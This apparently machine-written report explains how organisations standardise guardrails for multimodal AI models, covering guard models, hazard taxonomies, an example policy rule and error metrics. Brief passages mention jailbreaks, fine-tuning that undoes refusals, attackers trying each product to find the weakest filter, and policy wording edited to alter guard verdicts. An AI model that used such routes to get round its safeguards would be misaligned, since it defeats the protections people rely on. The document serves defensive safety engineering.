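# Standardising safety guardrails for multimodal AI models across many deployments

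## What guardrails are and why organisations standardise them

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that allows, blocks, changes or flags what goes into the model or what comes out of it. The model is usually a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused in many products. Each product, app or interface through which people use the model is a deployment. For example, ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator that OpenAI released in September 2026, reaches people through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and a programming interface that other firms use to build their own apps. OpenAI says its image products generate more than 3 billion images a week, an unaudited figure reported by The Next Web.

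A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of content (text, images, audio, video). Standardising guardrails means writing the rules and building the checks once, then applying them in every deployment, whatever kinds of content it handles.

### Training, refusal and guardrails

Developers can intervene in what a model learns, in how it responds, and in the software around it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats these as separate types of protection in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), alongside limits on who may use a model. People often use "guardrail" for any of these, and the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) also includes documentation and restrictive licences. A narrower sense, meaning checks outside the model, is more useful here because developers can reuse such checks across products without altering the model.

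The earliest guardrail is data filtering, in which developers remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns from it. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested this by training the same text-to-image model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. They generated 10,000 images from each version, nine-tenths of them from prompts written to provoke unsafe results. With 9.6% unsafe training images, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. With none, 16.6% were still unsafe, and removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged only reduced this to 13.6%. The most likely reason is that a model can combine harmless things it learned separately into something unsafe. Later training on a small set of entirely safe photographs also undid part of the benefit. "Unsafe" covered nine broad categories, from nudity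 to weapons, so these rates are weak evidence about the rarest and worst content.

Filtering training data has one advantage over later safeguards, because nobody downstream can reactivate an ability that the model never acquired. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates it among the most durable defences for models that anyone can download, but warns that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later.

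Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of refusals or rewarding them for giving a safe answer instead. The trained model is still capable of harm, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that training it on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals. A jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get past the refusals, can sometimes work too. Developers who patch each new jailbreak risk over-refusal, where the system refuses requests that the policy allows.

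OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows how refusal and guardrails together limit harmful images. OpenAI ran hostile prompts through two modes of the product. In the instant mode, 22.0% of the generated images violated its policy before any guardrail acted. In the thinking mode, which OpenAI had trained to steer harmful requests towards safe pictures, the share was 6.7%. The guardrails caught 96.1% of the violating images in the instant mode but only 87.5% in the thinking mode, perhaps because the violations that the better-trained model still produced were harder to spot. In both modes, just under 1% of all generated images were violations that the guardrails missed. OpenAI's own automated grader identified the violations.

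Strictly speaking, guardrails sit outside the model. *Multimodal Guardrails*, a design note from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes them as a layer between the foundation model and every other component of a system. This is practical because engineers can update or replace the layer without retraining the model, as Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues point out in *Foundation Models as Guardrails*. But the layer protects only the requests and responses that pass through it, so someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave the guardrail out. Even on hosted products, attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

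### One request through a product

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a woman he knows and types "make the dress transparent". The operator has already decided whether his account may edit photographs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes most of what can happen next.

A language model compares the request with the safety policy, the written rules on what content the company disallows and what happens when it appears. If the request breaks the rules, the product refuses it before it reaches the image generator. Otherwise a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and policy, examines all the text and images going into the generator. This input check includes analysing the photograph and prompt together to detect malicious edits, a step OpenAI did not list in its card for Images 2.0.

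If the request passes the earlier checks, the generator may still produce something harmless, such as a different dress. An output check then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Pictures that pass carry provenance marks in the form of an invisible watermark and metadata in an industry format called C2PA. These marks help other people recognise a picture as synthetic, but they do not stop harmful images. The final step is review after the event. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated analysis with human reviewers who look for patterns of misuse, and it suspends some of the accounts involved.

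Models need guardrails much more for some kinds of harm than for others. On prompts that OpenAI designed to produce violating images, one of the two models behind Images 2.5 produced a safe image 77.0% of the time across all categories, but only 10.4% of the time for sexual content. Guardrails blocked 89.1% of the sexual-content prompts, and 0.52% led to a violating image that the user would have seen. Without those guardrails, a company using the model would have had very little protection against sexual images.

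### Why each added modality adds work

Text and an image can each be harmless alone but harmful together. "Make the dress transparent" is an ordinary instruction when a fashion designer types it over a sketch, but it is harmful when applied to a photograph of a woman. A check that examines only the text must either allow the harmful request or block the designer's as well. Nguyen and colleagues find both errors in detectors that examine each kind of content in isolation.

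Researchers now build tests around such pairs. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) labels each test item by whether the text is safe, whether the image is safe, and whether the combination is safe. One of its test sets, SIUO, contains only safe text paired with safe images whose combined meaning can lead to unsafe output. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) adds a separate task for malicious editing of a harmless picture.

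A user's input can contain text, images, audio and video in fifteen different combinations, and a product may also return several of these at once. OpenAI moderates prompts, video frames, audio transcripts, scene descriptions and user comments for its video generator, Sora 2. Without outside help, models are vulnerable to attacks that mix media. Nguyen and colleagues cite a benchmark of 2,264 video-and-text pairs on which attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time on average.

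Some developers respond with a single guard model, such as *OmniGuard* (2025), that is trained to judge whether content breaks a safety policy and accepts any mixture of input types. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) identifies two opposite failures: overlooking a visual detail that changes the meaning of a request, and reading danger into a picture merely because it looks sensitive. Making a guard model pay more attention to pictures is therefore not enough. In tests reported in *CrossGuard* (2025), two existing defences stopped most attacks but also blocked a great many innocent questions about pictures, while two others let innocent questions through but missed far more attacks.

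### Severe violations

Most safety rules depend on context, but an organisation forbids a few categories of content in every deployment because the harm is grave or irreversible. Content in any of these categories is a severe violation.

Guardrails are meant to block content such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether a camera or a model produced it. Another example is sexual images of real people made without their consent, which users of xAI's chatbot Grok created from ordinary photographs in January 2026. A third is help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which images can provide as well as text. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for pictures such as infographics on making biotoxins, a bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI therefore rewrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images and applied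 it to all of the product's inputs and outputs.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that automated checks matter most where the relevant event is observable, the rule is crisp and someone must act before the harm occurs. Severe violations clearly meet the last condition, but the other two only unevenly. A photograph does not show whether the person in it consented, so a company needs a cruder rule, such as refusing sexual edits of any real person. Knowledge about pathogens is useful for vaccine research as well as weapons. Deciding to forbid something everywhere therefore does not determine how well a machine can recognise it.

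### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

Take an invented check that examines 10,000 requests, of which 100 truly break the policy.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all requests that violate the policy, is 1%. Recall is the share of violating requests that the check catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that actually violate the policy, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are mistakes, despite the 2% false-positive rate, because harmless requests outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1. If the product blocks everything flagged, the people who sent those 198 harmless requests experience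 over-refusal.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For this check it comes to about 0.46. Published comparisons of guard models rely on F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, but few organisations would consider a missed image of child abuse and a wrongly blocked holiday photograph equally serious.

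Even a low error rate can also mean many wrongly blocked items when a guardrail checks billions of them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes one guardrail used commercially across various AI agents, reports that its developers measured a false-block rate below 1%. A check that blocked 1% of 3 billion harmless images a week would stop 30 million of them.

### Forty filters or one

If a company has forty products that use generative models and each team writes its own filter, all forty teams have to collect examples of harmful text, pictures and sound, and pay to build and run the checks. CSIRO lists gathering such material and processing it in real time among the main costs of multimodal guardrails. Coverage will also be uneven, since some teams will have specialists and others only a list of banned words. Someone who wants a forbidden image needs only one product that will make it,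 so for severe violations the company is about as safe as its weakest filter. When a new jailbreak appears, every team has to hear of it, then write, test and release a fix.

With a shared pipeline, an organisation can build guardrails once and reuse them across deployments. OpenAI has moved in this direction. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a new image generator that drew on existing safety infrastructure, and Sora 2 in turn adopted protections from that generator. Shared guardrails can also be quicker to repair. *Persona Guardrail* describes keeping rules in configuration files that colleagues review, so that a policy change does not have to wait for an infrastructure change. This evidence comes from companies describing their own systems, not from controlled comparisons of shared and separate filters.

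A shared guardrail service has serious drawbacks because it is a single point of failure. If it stops working, the company must either halt forty products or run them unchecked, and any harmful content it can't detect will get through in all of them. Separate filters would give little protection against an attacker who can try each product in turn, but they would help more against harm that grows with the number of products affected. Any design that shares the checks carries the risk of an outage, and engineers have to plan for it.

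A shared set of rules may also fit no single product well. A sexual-health service needs anatomical pictures that a homework app for children should block, and a newsroom has to examine footage of war. Each deployment can set its own requirements on top of the common checks, but every exception brings back some of the inconsistency that standardising was meant to remove. The case for one standard is therefore strongest for severe violations, which no product has a reason to treat differently, and it weakens the more the right decision depends on who is asking and why.

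The pipeline begins with written rules and a hazard taxonomy, a defined list of harm categories used to write those rules, label data and report results. Classifiers, including guard models, apply the rules to particular content. Engineers place these checks before and after generation and give each one a threshold, the score above which it acts. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs its own detection methods and reporting route. A gateway, a shared service through which many products send their model traffic, then applies the checks across deployments. Testers attack the system before release, and staff monitor and repair it once it is in use. Governance covers who is responsible for each part, what the law requires and which outsiders may inspect the work.

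## Turning kinds of harm into written rules

Two reviewers can both support the rule "no sexual images of real people" and still disagree about a particular picture, because the rule does not specify whether a drawing counts as an image or whether a user may request a nude version of her own photograph. If a guard model receives only that rule, its decisions in such cases will depend on its training data and may differ from those of both reviewers. Policy writers therefore need a longer rule that covers such cases.

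### What a rule contains

Most policies define a category by listing both what is allowed and what is not. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, does this in its safety standard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) allows a response to describe the creation of a chemical or biological weapon but not to enable or encourage it. Because a sufficiently detailed description would also enable someone to make the weapon, the standard adds that even without any sign of bad intent, a model may not go beyond common knowledge, for example by assembling public facts into a plan.

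*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) uses "should not" and "can" lists for NVIDIA's dataset of the same name, which contains 34,248 labelled prompts and conversations for training guard models. A template on LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* page defines terms, then lists content that violates the policy (label 1) and content that does not (label 0). *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) separates the guidelines for deciding whether a post needs moderation, the label descriptions and the detailed rules, so that researchers can give a model some of these parts without the others.

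People can still disagree when they work from the same written definitions. NVIDIA's twelve annotators had written guidelines, group training every two weeks and a regularly updated sheet of example questions, but their agreement reached only about 74%. A rule therefore needs borderline examples with decisions, and an owner who settles new disputes and adds them to the rule as further examples.

Language models are sensitive to wording in ways that people are not. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) compared versions of the same policy used as model instructions. Structured versions were the most accurate and verbose ones the least. Two nearly identical versions had similar overall accuracy but produced different verdicts on the same items. Accuracy also rose on average as the policy covered more cases, so a policy should cover more cases in fewer words. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues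 (2025) present Binocular Labeling, a method for producing policies that yield unambiguous labels. They also trained a small model, CoPE, to interpret a written policy instead of memorising one, and they argue that such models turn a machine-learning task into a policy-writing one.

The 2026 paper *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that giving written rules to a general-purpose model is not stable enough on its own, partly because attackers can insert their own instructions, and that organisations must add evaluation and governance.

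A model can also learn a policy from labelled examples without reading the policy's full text. NVIDIA's researchers trained the same small model with full category descriptions and with category names alone. The average F1 was 0.793 with descriptions and 0.787 without, and the difference disappeared once they added examples of refusals. The annotators had worked from the full guidelines, so the model probably learned the rules from their labels.

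According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers must retrain a traditional classifier when a policy changes, whereas a model that reads the policy can apply the new text directly. A company that uses both may run two versions of a rule at once without noticing, which is one reason to number the versions and record the number with every decision.

### One rule written out

The following rule is invented, but it has all the parts that reviewers and software need.

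| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Sexual images of real people, version 1.0 |
| Owner | Head of image policy, who decides disputes and approves changes |
| Scope | Requests to create or edit pictures and video, and the results, in every product |
| Definition | The product must not create or alter an image so that it shows an identifiable real person naked, in see-through clothing, or in a sexual act or pose. |
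| Terms | *Real person*: anyone, living or dead, whom a viewer could recognise from a face, name, distinctive mark or uploaded photograph. *Image*: includes drawings and video frames. *Sexual pose*: one that draws attention to the genitals, buttocks or breasts. |
| Included | Making the clothes in an uploaded photograph transparent. Putting a named actor's face on a naked body. Both remain violations if the user claims to be the person shown, or to have that person's consent. |
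| Excluded | Sexual images of wholly fictional adults, which have their own rule. Anatomical drawings of nobody in particular. Changing the colour of a swimsuit. Written discussion of image-based abuse. |
| Borderline: allow | Brightening a beach photograph of a friend in a bikini, because the edit adds no exposure. A cartoon of a minister in oversized swimming trunks. |
| Borderline: refuse | A cartoon of the same minister naked. A nude of a famous singer whom the user describes but does not name. A patient's request to preview breast surgery on her own photograph; send this to the owner as a possible exclusion for version 1.1. |
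| Apparent age | If anyone shown could be under 18, stop and apply the rule on child sexual abuse material. |
| Severity | Critical |
| Action | Refuse the request. If an image is generated anyway, block it. Do not offer a rewritten version. Record the decision and the rule version. |
| Product settings | Products may add restrictions but may not remove any. |

Human reviewers and guard models work from the sentences. Other software needs only a few fixed values:

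```yaml
id: sexual-images-real-people
version: "1.0"
owner: head-of-image-policy
severity: critical
media: [image, video]
on_request: refuse
on_output: block
product_may_loosen: false
```

The rule is deliberately strict enough to block some harmless requests, including the patient's, because the product cannot verify who is asking. It does not cover sexual recordings in a real person's cloned voice, so a product that generates audio needs a wider definition or a separate rule.

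### From severity to action

Severity tiers save an organisation from choosing an action separately for every category. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small guard model for text and images, trained on 73 leaf categories, the finest level of its taxonomy. Its developers rated 19 of these critical, 28 high, 18 medium and 8 low. An organisation would forbid only a few severe violations in every deployment, far fewer than 19, so a "critical" rating does not by itself make a rule universal.

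*Guardrail policies*, documentation for the commercial product AQtive Guard, gives a simple example of linking severity tiers to actions. One setting blocks critical findings, and another redacts findings of medium severity or above. Blocking takes precedence when both apply, so critical findings are blocked, high and medium findings have only the sensitive passage removed, and low findings pass. Redaction suits a phone number in a message better than a sexual picture, so the action has to depend on the content's format as well as its severity tier.

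Severity is also separate from uncertainty about whether an item is harmful. AEGIS 2.0 has a separate label for ambiguous items, "Needs Caution", which was the majority verdict on 3,840 of the 29,048 examples that people labelled. A developer can treat these items as safe in a gaming assistant, where users expect dark humour, and as unsafe in a business product. NVIDIA's researchers treated them all as safe in their experiments. That would be a poor default for child sexual abuse, because ambiguity in an image does not make the possible harm less serious.

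*PRIME Guardrails*, a framework presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, starts by linking each category of content to an action. The P stands for policy specification, a schema that people can read. The schema is declarative, meaning that policy writers state the result they want for each category (allow, rewrite or refuse) and leave the steps to other software. They can change the policy without altering the underlying models.

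A separate component scores the risk in a request. A router then combines the score with the policy and uses fixed rules to select the action, so the same inputs always lead to the same choice. If the action is to rewrite, the router might remove political advocacy from a prompt and keep the rest of what the user wanted. The system also records decisions and reasons for refusal so auditors can check them.

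For image generators, PRIME adds a check on whether prompts about real people or events agree with verified sources. If a prompt does not, the router can refuse it or substitute a neutral, symbolic picture. The check addresses misinformation but not consent, so a company would still need something like the rule above. The evidence for PRIME is also thin, because its abstract offers only qualitative findings for its claims of speed and resistance to attack.

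### Three lists of harms

Individual rules sit within a hazard taxonomy, and organisations that adopt different taxonomies will file the same content differently.

| Taxonomy | Size | Sexual image of a real person | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 hazards | Sex-related crimes, which include sharing intimate content without consent | Indiscriminate weapons |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 12 core categories plus "Other", and 9 finer ones | Sexual, a rule that does not mention consent or real people | Guns and illegal weapons |
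| Shieldstral training list | 11 broad classes, 73 leaves | Probably sexual content, sexually explicit content or sex crimes | Indiscriminate weapons |

The lists differ partly because their makers had different purposes. MLCommons needed a common test for chatbots. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how the working group spent ten weeks developing a taxonomy, compared it with 17 others and tried to make the categories mutually exclusive. In version 1.0, a response may violate several categories, and annotators need only decide whether it violates any.

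NVIDIA wanted a list of harm categories that could grow. When no category fitted, annotators chose "Other" and described the problem in their own words. The researchers turned those descriptions into the nine finer categories, such as malware and manipulation. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) adapted the list for NVIDIA's newer multimodal guard model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. They count thirteen core categories because they include "Other", and they added economic harm.

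Shieldstral's developers combined 11 existing taxonomies from public datasets and inherited their unevenness. Hate and harassment have 15 leaf categories, while privacy has two.

### Why labels do not transfer

Merging categories is easy, but splitting them again requires someone to look at the original items. The AEGIS rule on guns and illegal weapons covers both firearms and biological agents. An organisation that wants examples of biological weapons cannot extract them by label, because a question about anthrax has the same label as one about an unlicensed pistol.

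*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) shows the same loss in a taxonomy taken directly from MLCommons. It merges the 12 hazards into seven groups so that each has enough training examples. Each group can be converted back into its original hazard codes, but the result no longer shows which hazard an item belonged to. The paper calls this conversion "lossy but consistent". It also widens the category for specialised advice and leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still unstable. As a result, two products can both claim to follow MLCommons but cover different harms.

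These differences make it harder to share data. Singh and colleagues report that there is no community-wide standard for harm categories, so combining datasets takes considerable work. Shieldstral's developers dealt with this by converting every label into a yes-or-no question about the content. They also checked the labels with a language model and discarded items where the model's answer did not match the label. This removes mistakes, but it may also remove items on which two policies really differ.

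Differences in categories also make it harder to compare models. To score their model on an older OpenAI dataset, NVIDIA's researchers had to match the dataset's categories to their own. For OpenAI's "violence", they accepted "violence", "criminal planning" or "guns and illegal weapons". Accepting more answers as correct makes the test easier.

To measure how much an unfamiliar taxonomy can matter, Shieldstral's developers wrote a test list of 52 leaf categories, none of which exactly matches a training category. An early version of the model, trained only on public data, caught 86.2% of violations in AEGIS 2.0 validation data but only 46.0% on the new list, with precision of about 91% on both. Some of that gap may come from the test items, which a language model wrote to be hard to tell apart. Even so, a single F1 score is weak evidence of how a guard model will perform under another organisation's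 rules.

An organisation can make its labelled pictures easier to reuse by labelling facts as well as categories. If annotators record separately whether a picture shows nudity, a recognisable person or someone who looks young, staff can later sort the same pictures under a new taxonomy. The labelling costs more at the start, but it preserves distinctions that a single label such as "sexual" would omit.

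### Fixed rules and adjustable rules

MLCommons divides hazards into three groups. Physical hazards, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and nonphysical ones, such as hate and defamation, form a baseline for all models in all regions. The two contextual hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, and an organisation may switch them off. An erotic fiction service can switch off the sexual content hazard and still apply the rules on child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes.

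Switching off a category is safe only if it isn't needed to catch severe harm. Under AEGIS 2.0, a company that disabled "Sexual" for an adult product would also lose the category most likely to catch sexual images of real people. Sexual content involving minors would remain covered because NVIDIA made it a separate category, partly so that it could later moderate categories separately for different customers. Any company that lets products adjust their rules should also give non-consensual sexual content its own category.

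The MLCommons baseline covers much more than severe violations, including intellectual property and privacy. A company can choose a shorter list by asking whether any legitimate product needs the content and whether anyone could undo the harm from a single failure. The wording of a fixed rule should then leave little room for context. In AILuminate, a response may describe a violent crime but may not describe the sexual abuse of a child, though it may give information about such abuse.

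Outside these limits, rules can reasonably differ between products. OpenAI worked with outside groups, including Common Sense Media, on policies for protecting teenagers, which it published as prompts that developers can adapt. These policies might suit a homework app unchanged but would be too strict for a general assistant for adults. The gateway can enforce product-specific rules alongside the fixed ones.

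### What is hard to write down for images

**Apparent age.** Text can state that a character is 15, but age in a picture has to be judged by appearance, and a generated person has no birth date. A rule for images can therefore only refer to someone who appears to be under 18, and it must say what to do when age is unclear. MLCommons tells annotators to assume benign intent when content is ambiguous and to send truly borderline cases for review. For sexual images, it is safer to assume that a person of unclear age is a minor, although this means refusing some pictures of adults who look young.

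**Consent.** A photograph cannot show consent, so a rule that took consent into account would have to rely on other evidence. A signed release might help a film studio, but a consumer product has no reliable way to check one, and people can withdraw consent later.

The MLCommons test for defamation is whether a statement is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. This test does not separate satire from a smear, because caricature is false on purpose. Policy writers can instead use visible features, such as whether a picture looks like a photograph. This is also imperfect, because someone can crop out the caption that made a realistic picture an obvious joke.

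MLCommons allows clinical descriptions of sexual organs, meaning descriptions in neutral language. Pictures have no equally clear marker of medical use, since the same view of a body may appear in a textbook or on a pornography site. Rules for news use are easier to write if they distinguish between examining an image and making one. A journalist may need a model to describe a real photograph of a massacre, but a generated photograph is not evidence that the massacre happened.

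**Cultural difference.** *Aegis2.0* lists example image prompts in increasing order of difficulty and rates one, a request for a 19th-century Japanese woman with black teeth, as "slightly unsafe" without giving a reason. Married women in Japan customarily blackened their teeth at the time, and a reviewer who knew this might see an ordinary historical portrait. Singh and colleagues warn that safety labels can reflect annotators' cultural backgrounds, and that models trained on them may over-block some communities while missing harms in less familiar dialects and settings.

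### One rulebook for many countries

A company that writes its rules in one country and applies them everywhere imposes that country's views on nudity, religion and insult on people who had no part in the decision. AILuminate version 1.0 treats all locales alike, but acknowledges that it needs to expand to reflect regional requirements and cultural nuances. AEGIS 2.0 tries to be inclusive by forbidding prejudice towards any group protected by law in Germany, the UK, the USA "or any other country". No annotator could know all those laws, so annotators will probably rely on their own country's.

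The usual reply is that local rules can add to a common minimum. MLCommons presents its baseline this way and expects some providers to be stricter. This helps a country or product that wants more protection, but not people who find the minimum too strict, because local rules can't loosen it. Local additions can also be oppressive, for example if a government demands a ban on mocking its leaders.

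The objection is strongest against a long list of universal rules. Few societies would defend sexual images of children or assistance with mass-casualty weapons, but they disagree widely about blasphemy, nudity in art and what counts as hateful. A company that limits its fixed rules to severe violations imposes much less, but it has to find people with local knowledge to write and maintain the other rules.

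## Classifiers that judge text, images, audio and video

A guard model classifies each picture or message in a product as breaking the company's written rules or not, and usually has to do so in a fraction of a second. Developers made most recent guard models by training small general-purpose models on examples labelled as breaking a rule or not.

### From a question to a score

*Shieldstral*, published in July 2026, describes one of the simplest designs. The model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its developers built it on Ministral-3B, a general model that accepts text and images. Apart from a fixed opening message, each check has three parts:

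- **Instruction:** the kind of content under review and how strict to be.
- **Query:** one yes-or-no question.
- **Document:** the content itself, which can be a prompt, a response, both together, or an image with or without text.

To apply the rule on sexual images of real people, a company could write an instruction that asks for a strict standard. The query would be "Does this image show an identifiable real person naked or in see-through clothing?" and the document would be the picture the generator has just produced.

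Shieldstral does not write a sentence in reply. Like any language model, it assigns a number called a logit to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so s = 7.39 ÷ 9.04, or about 0.82. The developers set the threshold at 0.5, so the check flags this picture. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so logits of 5.0 and 3.5 would give the same score, and equal logits always give 0.5.

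The developers duplicated violating examples to balance the training data, so violations were probably far more common there than in ordinary traffic. A score of 0.82 therefore does not mean that the picture has an 82% chance of breaking the rule. A company has to choose its threshold using its own traffic, and 0.5 may be a poor choice for rare harms.

Each check in this design answers only one question, so a company with twelve rules must either run the model twelve times on every picture or ask one broad question and not learn which rule the picture broke.

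### Teaching the model to use the question

A model that has learned only to separate safe from unsafe content could answer "yes" to any question about a violent text. Shieldstral's training data counters this with contrastive pairs, in which the content stays the same and the question changes. One example is a message encouraging someone to set a place on fire while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category that the message does not fall into. The model has to use the question to get both answers right.

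The developers made some pairs from public datasets by asking about categories that the original annotators had not marked. This works only if the annotators marked every category that applied. If they labelled a post as hateful but overlooked a threat in it, the model learns from the pair that the post contains no threat. For other pairs, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not the most similar rule.

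Adding the rewritten examples to the training data raised recall on the unfamiliar categories from 46.0% to 95.0%, but lowered precision from about 91% to 75.9%. The developers then blended this version's parameters with those of two other models, one trained only on public data and one a general chat model. Blending raised precision to 92.0% and lowered recall to 85.7%. The final model therefore raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations than the version before blending, a trade-off a company might not want for severe violations.

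Of the 54.1 million samples used in this training, 45.2 million were public text, 4.4 million were rewritten text and only 4.5 million, about 8%, included images. A language model can rewrite harmless text to make it harmful but can't do this to a photograph, so the developers varied the questions instead, using about 2,000 wordings across 14 visual categories. Around 30% of the questions were reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?" Ordinary photographs served as harmless examples. These methods added no new harmful images, so the model was trained only on the kinds found in existing datasets.

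For images with accompanying text, Shieldstral's developers asked about the image alone, the text alone and the two together. They labelled the combination unsafe if either part was unsafe. Under that rule, a photograph of a clothed woman with the words "make the dress transparent" would be labelled safe, because each part is harmless alone. Shieldstral may learn about such combinations from other examples, but it cannot learn about them from examples labelled this way.

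On three image test sets with about 3,750 items in total, *Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 83.8%, against 77.6% for the next-best model, OmniGuard. These sets mostly test whether a picture is harmful in itself, so the results are good evidence for an output check on finished images but weak evidence for an input check on edit requests.

### NVIDIA's moderator for conversations with pictures

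In August 2026, Singh and colleagues described Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, a guard model with 4 billion parameters that NVIDIA trained explicitly in 12 languages. It takes a user's text, an optional image and an optional reply from an AI assistant, and labels the user's input and the reply separately as safe or unsafe. Operators can also ask for a list of violated categories, supply their own policy, or have the model write brief reasoning before it gives the labels.

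Because the model outputs a word rather than a score, operators have no threshold to adjust. They would have to extract the probabilities behind the word or change the policy text.

NVIDIA prioritised the quality of its images over their number. It says that earlier multimodal safety datasets rely heavily on synthetic images, which are often blurry. In its own human-labelled data, 99% of the training images are real photographs or text on a plain background. Annotators worked 25–30% more slowly when finding a photograph to match a written caption than when writing a prompt for a photograph they were given. One person labelled each example, a quality check followed, and an audit covered a random 10%. NVIDIA's annotators often disagreed when labelling its earlier text dataset, so some of these labels probably reflect one person's reading of a borderline case.

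On two tests where the request has to be interpreted together with the picture, NVIDIA's model had an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.68 for the best baseline, Gemma 3-4B. NVIDIA built its model from Gemma 3-4B, a general model, so the difference mainly shows how much the safety training added. Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, scored 0.65 and 0.61. On text alone, NVIDIA's model was slightly worse than Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's text-only guard (average F1 for prompts was 0.85 against 0.89), so a company whose products handle only text would gain little by switching.

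NVIDIA's model was also faster. It took 76 milliseconds to finish its answer on an image with text, while Llama Guard 4 took 118. These times are for one request at a time, without reasoning, on a single high-end NVIDIA processor.

The model raised false alarms most often on documents, wrongly flagging 6.0% of harmless items in a test of scanned documents, compared with 1.5% for Llama Guard 4. It did better than Llama Guard 4 on university-level questions with pictures, at 3.0% against 6.1%, and both models flagged only 0.1% of school science diagrams. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model flags documents because they can look like private information. At a 6.0% rate, a product that processes invoices would wrongly flag about 60 of every 1,000 harmless pages.

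All these figures for Shieldstral and Nemotron come from the organisations that made them. Even honest measurements can be hard to compare. On a test set called VLGuard, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.65 in NVIDIA's paper but only 0.41 in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competing guard model. NVIDIA tested pictures together with text requests, whereas *GuardReasoner-Omni* lists VLGuard as an image-only test, and this probably explains much of the gap. An older version, Llama Guard 3 Vision, was designed for conversations about images. It scored 0.35 in NVIDIA's test and zero in *OmniGuard*, where it labelled every image without text as safe. A company that wants to screen finished pictures should therefore test a guard on finished pictures, whatever its published score on "multimodal" tests.

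### Fixed categories and supplied policies

Meta's Llama Guard models, first released in 2023, are the best-known example of guards with a fixed list of categories. Llama Guard 3 sorts text into 14 hazard categories based on the MLCommons list and supports eight languages. Llama Guard 3 Vision extends this to images, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 combines the abilities of both models. On five text tests in *OmniGuard*, average F1 rose from 32.7% for the first version to 61.1% for the second and 66.0% for the third.

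A fixed list of categories helps standardisation because every product gets the same definitions and one set of test results applies to all of them. But developers must retrain the model to change a category, and products with opposite needs receive the same label for the same text.

Other guards take the policy at run time, as Shieldstral does through its query. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has a 20-billion-parameter version, reasons about a written policy before giving a label, but it accepts only text.

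| Guard model | Parameters | Content | Source of the rule | Output |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text and images | Fixed list | Label |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Text and images | Question supplied at run time | Score |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Text | Policy supplied at run time | Reasoning, then label |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | Text and one image | Default list or supplied policy | Label, with reasoning if requested |

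Shieldstral's developers also tested other guards on their list of unfamiliar categories. gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%, while most guards with fixed categories did much worse. The test puts those guards at a disadvantage, because each pair contains one text that breaks the rule being tested and another that breaks a neighbouring rule, and a guard that can only output a general "unsafe" label will flag both. Flagging both would be correct for a company that forbids both kinds of content. The test measures whether a guard can distinguish between rules, which matters most when the rules lead to different actions or when some products allow one of the categories.

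A supplied policy also lets anyone who can edit its wording alter the verdicts, which can break the guardrail. Engineers should therefore retest the guard after each change. For severe violations, the central team should keep the wording where product teams cannot replace it.

### Whether written reasoning improves accuracy

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Working through a policy step by step is meant to help them apply unusual rules and judge borderline content, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

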